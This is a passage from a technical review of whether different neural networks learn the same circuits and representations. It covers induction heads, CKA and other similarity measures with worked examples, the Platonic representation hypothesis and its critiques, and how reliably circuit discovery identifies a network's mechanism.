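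Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) support the finding about the convolution in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained several designs on an artificial task in which a model has to recall which two items were paired earlier in the text. Transformers and a design called Based fully solved it by induction. Mamba came close, also by induction, using its short convolutions. Most of the other designs related to Mamba seemed to work out the pairing only at the end of the text, in a single layer.

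On a related task, Arora and colleagues removed the short convolutions that Mamba normally uses for induction, and found that it could then learn a form more like a transformer's. So the architecture does not completely determine the circuit. But the designs that did not use induction are a counterexample to the idea that every model trained on a task learns the same method. Arora and colleagues emphasise that models with similar accuracy can work in substantially different ways.

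Mamba may also need longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026). The evidence for this is weaker, because it consists of similarities between Mamba's states at matching points in repeated text, and the paper takes its description of transformer behavior from Olsson and colleagues.

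### Comparisons that do not start from a known circuit

Researchers can also extract a circuit automatically from each model and compare the results, rather than look for a particular circuit. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) did this for modular arithmetic in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. The circuits shared 52% to 82% of their structure. According to the paper, calling such patterns universal would require much broader evidence.

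These percentages are hard to interpret without a noise floor. Structure is also only part of what makes two circuits alike. For example, networks that use different frequencies to add numbers could have the same pattern of connections.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares how tasks group together in different models, without matching the models' components. For each of five models, the researchers extracted circuits for ten tasks, including arithmetic, spelling and grammar. They then tested how well each task's circuit performed the other tasks, and grouped tasks whose circuits had similar results. Language circuits generally grouped separately from arithmetic circuits, and the groupings were fairly stable across the ten pairs of models.

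Testing whether a circuit can do a task gives causal evidence about the model that contains it. But the comparison between models covers only how the tasks relate to one another, so the result suggests that the models organize tasks similarly, without showing that they do each task the same way. Two models might both keep arithmetic separate from grammar and still do arithmetic in unrelated ways.

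The results of automatic extraction also depend on the examples researchers choose. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit extracted from one version of a task often failed on another version, even in the same model. If researchers used different prompts for two models, they could easily mistake a difference between the prompts for a difference between the models.

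### Is induction a typical case?

Induction is probably a favourable case for universality. Repeated names and phrases are common in almost any text, so training strongly favours learning to continue them. Olsson and colleagues noticed that induction heads form at the same time as a visible bump in the training curve, which averages the errors on very many tokens. They point out that the effect of learning an ability such as arithmetic would be too small to see in that curve. If a less common ability improves predictions only slightly, training may put much less pressure on different models to learn it, or to learn it in the same way.

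The task is also very simple, with a limited number of ways to find what followed an earlier token. Researchers have still found at least three. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* found that circuits for natural-language tasks were more spread out, and harder to divide into parts with separate functions, than circuits for tasks with clear mathematical rules. Circuits for ordinary language may therefore be harder to compare, whether or not models share them.

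The successes are also not independent of one another. Induction heads are part of the circuit for working out who receives something, and they also support the task with years, so models that share induction heads will share part of these larger circuits too. Finding all three in several models is therefore weaker evidence for universality than finding three unrelated circuits would be.

Researchers also tend to look for circuits they already know about, which biases the evidence. Olsson and colleagues had discovered induction heads in two-layer models before they searched for them in larger ones. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that others had already studied, partly because this gave them clues about how Pythia would do them. Wang and colleagues chose induction because it was simple and well understood. Such a search can show that a known circuit recurs, but it would miss a circuit that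 exists only in the new model. Researchers may also be less likely to publish results about circuits they looked for and didn't find.

This bias does not explain the induction results. The three example heads that Olsson and colleagues describe gave between 75% and 94% of their attention to the one token that induction predicts, in random text where many other tokens were available. The best of the 40-layer model's 1,600 attention heads would score fairly well on many tests by luck, but chance could not plausibly produce scores that high. The bias does affect what we can infer about other circuits, because researchers did not choose induction at random from everything language models do.

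Researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing abilities without knowing how any model performs them, tracing the circuits separately in each model, and reporting how many match. Nobody seems to have done this for language models on a large scale. The causal comparisons of known circuits stop at models with 2.8 billion parameters, and the correlational evidence from Olsson and colleagues stops at 13 billion. Researchers have largely not tested whether the strongest current models use these circuits in the same way or have others that small models lack.

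## What do overall similarity scores show?

Comparing two whole layers is much easier than tracing circuits in a large model. Researchers run the same inputs through two networks, record the activations of one layer in each, and calculate a similarity score. This works for networks of any size or design, so much of the evidence for the broadest claims about universality comes from such scores. But the scores compare only activations, not the connections that produce or use them.

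### Four ways to compare two layers

Suppose researchers show n images to two networks and compare one layer from each. They record the first layer's activations in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and the second layer's in a table Y. They then centre the data by subtracting each column's average. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, a useful score must stay the same when the columns are reordered. Scores from the four main methods also stay the same under many other changes to the tables.

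Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is usually the average of these correlations.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar each pair of images is within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities.

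Nearest-neighbour overlap lists the k images closest to each image in each network. The score is the average share of the two lists that match:

overlap = average over all images of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

Stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small new layer. Researchers train only this new layer, which usually applies a linear transformation and adds a constant. If the combined network performs well, the first network's activations contain the information the second network's later layers need.

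| Method | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation, including rotations and stretching some directions more than others |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reordering neurons, and scaling the whole layer up or down |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that leaves each input with the same k nearest neighbours, even a nonlinear one |
| Stitching | Any difference the new layer can undo, and any information the later layers do not use |

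Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score ignoring every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between layers whose activations vary in as many independent directions as there are inputs. Wide layers can easily meet this condition when the test set is small. Two variants of CCA try to reduce such problems. SVCCA first discards the directions in which activations vary least, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the layer's activity.

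### What a CKA score can hide

For centred data, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Here Yᵀ is the table Y with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the neurons of one layer vary together with those of the other. The bottom adjusts for the size of the activations, so identical layers score 1.

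Let u, v and w be three centred features that are uncorrelated with one another, each scaled to have length 1. Two networks have the layers

X = [10u, v] and Y = [10u, w].

The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 10 × 10 = 100, so the top of the fraction is 10,000. XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √10,001, and YᵀY has the same norm. The score is therefore

10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999.

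The second features have nothing in common, but they vary so little compared with the first that they barely affect the CKA score. If the networks base their answers on the second feature, those answers could be unrelated despite the nearly perfect score. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Neighbour overlap could also reveal the difference if u took only two values, such as one for indoor photographs and one for outdoor. Within each group, v or w alone would then determine which images were closest.

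CKA can also be misleadingly low. The layer Z = [u, 10v] contains the same two features as X in different proportions. CCA gives X and Z a score of 1, but their CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. The weights in a later layer could cancel the difference exactly, so two networks with these layers could have the same features, connect them in the same way and always produce the same outputs.

Kornblith and colleagues chose to give more weight to directions with more variation, and showed that CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by how much of the activity it explains. Networks trained from different seeds tend to share their largest directions, and the smaller ones may be partly noise. In networks that sort images into ten classes, the shared part of the last layer before the output had only about ten dimensions. Whether the other directions are noise depends on how later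 layers use them, which CKA does not measure.

A single input can also dominate the score. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers took two identical representations and moved one input in one of the copies. This reduced their CKA almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. If one point is far enough from the others, it accounts for nearly all the variation in its layer. The same researchers could also alter several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the network did.

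### Do the scores track what networks can do?

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design but different seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the versions of CCA. In transformers, all the methods did reasonably well. This is good evidence that CKA can match up layers. But a measure passes this test if it scores the right layer higher than the others, so it could pass while missing differences that affect the networks' answers.

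Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued for a stricter standard, under which a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT one at a time, starting with the smallest, and tested along the way how well a simple classifier could use what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With nothing deleted, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

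A change counted as detectable once it altered the score more than a new random seed did. Procrustes distance, the second measure in the table, is the distance that remains between two layers after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
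| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected a difference only after the layer had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, so the problem in the worked example also occurs in a real network. PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It scored the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Changing the seed therefore affected the score more than a large change in depth did.

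Ding and colleagues then compared the scores with measured differences in performance across 30,480 examples. Procrustes distance did consistently well. But on one set of models, which differed in how they handled unfamiliar kinds of data, none of the measures did better than chance.

Stitching tests whether the later layers can use the activations, but the new layer can learn part of the task itself, which makes two networks look more compatible than they are. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests estimating this effect by stitching from a network with random weights. It also proves that high similarity between two representations, measured much as in CKA, implies a small error after stitching. Low similarity does not imply a large error, and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that stitched networks can perform well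 even when CKA drops markedly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also reports large disagreements between CKA and stitching.

Similarity scores also depend on the inputs, so two models that look similar on one set of images may look less similar on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that how consistent the scores are across datasets depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size.

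### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on similarity scores. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs, goals and kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the models are supposed to represent the world that produced both.

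Huh and colleagues drew partly on earlier stitching experiments. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that networks trained on two different photograph collections could be stitched together and still perform well, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models using neighbour overlap. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

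Their best-known test compared models trained on text with models trained on images. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to the image models and the captions to the language models, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours in an image model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The test used 1,024 pairs and the ten nearest neighbours of each. An image model and a language model generally agreed more when either one was better.

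The highest overlap score was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning the models shared about 16% of their neighbours. This is small but well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

They give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **More tasks:** Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the options.
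- **More capacity:** If there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to find it.
- **Simplicity:** Large networks could fit their data in many complicated ways, but networks tend to learn simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size.

The second reason holds only if there is one best representation. Even modular addition, with a prime modulus, has many equally good choices of frequency, and making the network larger does not make any of them better than the others. The first reason is stronger, but it could still leave more than one option.

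Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence provably happens. In this world, each event has exactly one image and one description. A network learns to tell whether two observations a and b tend to occur close together, and it ends up representing their similarity as

log [P(a given b) / P(a)],

plus a constant. This is positive if seeing b makes a more likely. Since every image corresponds to exactly one description, two descriptions occur together exactly as often as the matching images do. A network trained on images and one trained on text would therefore learn the same similarities.

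Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and pictures cannot easily express a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the missing information would limit the agreement. In support, they found that longer, more detailed captions increased agreement. They also note that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge.

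### How much of the agreement is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they learned. Wider layers have higher CKA scores by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers to choose from when they report only the best match.

The chance level of CKA follows a simple formula. If the activations of two layers effectively vary in D₁ and D₂ dimensions, then randomly pairing n inputs gives an average CKA of

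√(D₁ · D₂) / (n − 1).

With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01 for two layers with ten effective dimensions each and about 0.10 for two layers with a hundred each. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), however wide the layers are.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. They took as a threshold t the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded, and calculated

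corrected score = (score − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if the score was below t. Where the original study had reported the best pair of layers, they also took the best pair in each shuffle.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

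Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the models agree most. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, the correction can reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers or last layers, the trend with size kept its direction after correction. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement remains an open question.

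### How fine is the agreement?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour overlap in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours might simply be the other vehicles, and two models can agree on that without agreeing on much else. Among millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours in an image model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model may be captions about the same make of car.

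Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million others. The overlap for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. An overlap of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times the chance level, but they argue that this is irrelevant because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

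Part of this fall was to be expected because, as Shi and colleagues point out, ten neighbours out of 15 million are much closer together than ten out of 1,024, so the larger test requires finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues found the same and interpret the stable overlap as agreement about broad categories only. Their best evidence that finer agreement is possible comes from pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. Two language models or two image models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 with the same large collections.

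Koepke and colleagues also tested whether poor captions explain the gap. They used captions of up to 500 words for a set of ImageNet photographs, and found that agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the agreement between image and language models was 83% to 92% as high as that between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as high when measured by the full ranking of distances between pictures. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in the CKA scores. As in the worked example, a few large shared features can produce a high score while many smaller ones differ.

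The predicted trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. For four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with the image models less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued for two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. The image models were the same throughout, so better ones might still have raised the agreement.

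These studies disagree more about what should count as convergence than about the measurements. Models trained on images and text clearly share a broad organisation. Taken literally, the original hypothesis implies that ideal models would agree on all distances, but models can pass the test used as evidence for it with much less agreement. The studies show that existing models agree only weakly at finer levels, but they can't rule out stronger agreement in future models.

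### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The argument that more tasks leave fewer options is a version of the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 to explain why artificial networks resemble brains. They argued that harder tasks have fewer and less varied solutions, an inverse relationship that gives the principle its name. Two systems that both solve a hard task are therefore likely to resemble each other.

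The principle began as an informal argument, and Yamins and Nayebi turned a version of it into theorems about networks that solve the same task in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). The Platonic hypothesis also covers networks with different tasks, so it predicts convergence where these theorems do not apply. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish weak alignment, where a linear transformation plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual neurons match except for their order and scale.

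Their first theorem shows that weak alignment in two neighbouring layers can force strong alignment in the earlier one. A neuron that computes max(0, z) has a sharp bend in its output where z crosses zero. A linear transformation cannot create or remove bends. If such transformations connect the two networks before and after max(0, z) is applied, the bends must occur for the same inputs in both networks, so the neurons that cause them must correspond.

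This applies only to neurons that the network uses, meaning that some inputs fall on each side of the bend and the next layer draws on the result. If the task cannot be solved with fewer than m used neurons in a layer of d neurons, then

share of neurons that match ≥ m / d.

Here, the difficulty of a task is the number of neurons it requires. If a task requires at least 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 80% of the layer's neurons must match, but the theorem guarantees only 10% for a task that requires just 10.

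According to a second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned in a late layer and have no redundant neurons, their earlier layers must also align, one after another, working backwards. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. There are exceptions, but randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one. Further theorems allow for imperfect alignment, with guarantees that weaken as the errors grow.

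The conclusion that convergence is "mathematically inevitable" depends on these conditions, and trained networks may not meet them. Training does not choose weights at random, so it could favour the exceptions, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how close real networks are to minimal. They suspect that many tasks require a substantial share of a layer's neurons, because larger language models keep improving. They propose testing this by removing neurons or training narrower networks.

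Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for only about 1% to 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Yamins and Nayebi expect the theory to cover such neurons, so at least one of its conditions probably doesn't hold in these models. The models may have many redundant neurons, or their layers may not be aligned closely enough.

The second theorem also assumes that the networks' late layers already match, which correct answers alone don't guarantee. Two networks that add modulo 113 with different frequencies can give the same answer to every sum. But if they follow the Clock formula exactly, no linear transformation turns one network's scores into the other's, so the theorem does not apply to them.

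Yamins and Nayebi cite some support for the general idea from experiments on recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar across seeds but their weights more different. So a harder task may allow fewer patterns of activity without reducing the number of ways to produce them.

### Why similar layers do not imply the same circuit

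Two networks can have identical representations and different circuits. Suppose both have one neuron that detects fur and another that detects the shape of a dog, but the first network identifies dogs by fur and the second by shape. Suppose also that every furry animal in the test photographs is a dog, so the two neurons are active on the same photographs. On these photographs, the two networks' activations are the same in every layer, so CCA, CKA and neighbour overlap give perfect scores, and stitching works perfectly. But removing the fur neuron would stop only the first network from recognising dogs, and only the first network would mistake a bear for a dog.

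More varied photographs would reveal this particular difference, but researchers would have to know which ones to include. An intervention can reveal it with the original photographs.

Low scores do not show that circuits differ, either. Duplicating some of a layer's neurons and halving the weights that lead out of them and their copies can change the layer's CKA score without changing the network's output. Shi and colleagues proved a related result for linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. The next layer can undo any invertible change to the compressed version, so many different representations give equally good reconstructions. Under an idealised form of training, two runs from random starting weights almost certainly have a CKA below 1, however much data they receive. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the representations agree. The theorem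 covers only linear autoencoders, and several of its predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested other trained networks.

Scores can also group networks by architecture, which may not correspond to how they solve a task. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks trained on the same three tasks. With both SVCCA and CKA, networks of the same architecture tended to cluster together. This shows that architecture affects the representations, but not whether networks with different architectures solve the tasks differently.

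In an extreme case, two of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition had no frequencies in common. Waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated across the 113 numbers, so every entry of YᵀX is zero when X contains the first network's circles and Y contains the second's. CKA and CCA are therefore both exactly zero, the lowest possible score, even though both networks add by the same method.

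## Can the circuit in a single network be pinned down?

A researcher who finds different circuits in two networks and concludes that the networks work differently is assuming that each network has only one circuit for the task. If several circuits in the same network pass every test, the researcher might have found two different ones by searching the first network twice, and the difference would then come from the method. We therefore need to know how much the results vary within one network before comparing networks.

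Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and a set of stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They tested the two main strategies for finding an explanation. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The other is to propose an algorithm and then look for where the network carries it out.

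### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

For the first strategy, they tried every way of deleting parts of the network and ran what was left on its own. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. An interpretation passed only if the gates assigned to later neurons followed from those assigned to earlier ones. Even so, each circuit had an average of 536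 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

For the second strategy, they wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each candidate set of neurons by copying its values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

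If two researchers each picked one of this network's 85 circuits at random, they would pick the same one only about 1% of the time. The raw counts exaggerate the variety, because two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately. But some of the explanations are incompatible because they involve different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Huh and colleagues expected more tasks to leave fewer suitable representations, and this reduction is a similar effect within one network.

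Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These tasks are so simple that tests on them can rule out few explanations. Apart from some random noise, a network with two binary inputs has only four cases on which two explanations could disagree. A language model can be tested on far more cases, but it also has far more parts that could form a circuit. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

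### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave this open. For someone who wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but lead to the same predictions.

If uniqueness does matter, researchers will need stricter tests. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the options to one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and that researchers should check it against several criteria.

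Comparing networks takes more than a useful explanation of each. Two researchers could find different useful explanations of the same network and wrongly conclude that they had studied different networks. They could avoid this by comparing all the explanations that pass the tests in each network, instead of one from each. Sun and Toneva's method is a step in this direction, because it groups interpretations that the same networks implement. But a complete list is only possible for tiny networks.

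### Can researchers find any algorithm in any network?

The second strategy has another problem. A network may spread one step of an algorithm over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. If the output changes as the algorithm's output would, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

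Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as with all possible texts.
- Each layer keeps enough information to tell every input apart.
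- For each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the map can identify each input from its activations and then output new activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. Researchers would then credit the network with computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using Pythia models and the task of working out who receives something. They tried to align the models with an algorithm that had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names in the sentence. With a flexible map, the alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which could not do the task.

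Philosophers have a similar problem in defining what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under simple definitions, a system can count as running almost any program. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), philosophers had presumed that stricter requirements, such as the right causal relations, would solve the problem. The theorem shows that causal requirements don't solve it if the mapping is unrestricted.

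The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so the map may not work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the alignment failed. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Restricting the map therefore makes alignment more informative, as does testing it on new kinds of examples. But researchers have not agreed on how to choose the restriction, because networks may represent some features nonlinearly.

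Even a linear map can produce misleading evidence. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swapping the supposed gender feature between sentences changed the verb as the rule predicted, because the map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activations, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

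They found the same problem with a more plausible rule. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the carried 1 as a separate feature. They found a map that seemed to locate this feature, since using it to remove the carry changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when they ablated the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably does not rely on these dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

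If two networks both align with an algorithm, that is therefore weak evidence that they share it. Researchers should at least check that the same kind of map fails on untrained networks and absurd rules. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends running every method on such null baselines. Its main example of conflicting explanations is the dispute about permutation networks.

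Comparing single circuits tends to exaggerate the differences between networks, and can make even identical networks look different. Using a flexible alignment map tends to hide real differences.

### How much does the circuit change from run to run?

Nobody can list all the valid circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and see whether they find the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) does this for GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. It treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample.

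A typical search has three stages:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection affects the output.
2. Average these effects over many prompts.
3. Keep the connections with the largest averages.

Each stage can add variation. The effect of a connection varied greatly from prompt to prompt, even when the researchers measured it exactly. Most searches use a faster approximation, which adds error. The cutoff in the last stage can then turn a small difference in score into a different circuit. When the researchers resampled the prompts, reworded them or changed the search settings, they often got very different circuits.

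Better methods can remove some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a score that follows each activation more closely as the input changes from one prompt to another. Circuits found from different samples overlapped at least as much with this score as with the standard score, and often more.

But the wording of the prompts still mattered. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so there may be no single circuit for the whole task.

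### Are different circuits different mechanisms?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits can differ in their connections and still carry out the same computation. They used a copying task in which a model sees five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target next, as an induction head would.

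One study kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. It used four frequency bands and a control condition with a natural mixture of common and rare tokens. For each of these five conditions, it drew three samples of prompts and ran a circuit search on each sample in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

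They measured the overlap between two circuits as

overlap = (number of connections in both circuits) / (number of connections in either circuit).

| Model | Overlap, same condition but different samples | Overlap, different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Token frequency had a statistically significant effect on the circuits in every model, but most of the disagreement was already present between samples from the same condition.

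Further tests suggested that the varying connections did not represent separate mechanisms. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Keeping only the connections found in all five conditions was too strict, recovering just 14% in the largest model. Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the connections common to all five conditions, as were induction heads in the larger models.

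The researchers also tested the connections that appeared in only one condition. In the largest model, adding these to the connections found in all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on prompts from that condition and by 73 points on prompts from the others. Connections specialised for rare or common tokens should have helped much less on prompts from the other conditions.

In a third test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied activations at the final position from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

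Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. If either of two connections can do a job, the search can remove one of them but not both, and a slight change in the prompts may affect which one it keeps.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorised. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Because the tests could detect this difference, their failure to find one in the Pythia models is more convincing.

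These results partly answer Méloux and colleagues. They confirm that language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters can have many valid circuits for one task, but suggest that these circuits can be different subsets of the same mechanism. If so, researchers might get more consistent comparisons by using the connections that recur across several searches.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared sets of connections but did not test whether the same set could be interpreted as incompatible algorithms, as happened in the XOR network. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model has one mechanism with interchangeable parts or several independent pathways that do the same job. Their search either kept a connection at every position in the text or removed it everywhere, so the search could have missed differences in where the model uses the connection.

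The circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger. In a smaller replication with subject–verb agreement, connections again transferred well between frequency bands, but the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

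The apparent conflict with the results on templates may arise because the studies varied different things. Changing token frequency doesn't change the prompt's structure, whereas a new template can rearrange the subject and verb. A model could use one mechanism for all the frequency bands but several for different kinds of sentence.

### A worked noise floor

Suppose two searches of network A each produce a circuit with 20 connections, and 10 connections appear in both. Together the circuits contain 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 different connections, so their overlap, which is the noise floor, is 10/30, or 0.33.

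Now suppose that a search of network B also produces 20 connections, and that 10 of them are the same as A's after we match B's components to A's. The overlap is again 0.33. This score is no evidence that the networks differ, because two searches of A overlap by the same amount. Someone who expected identical networks to score 1 would wrongly conclude that A and B were very different.

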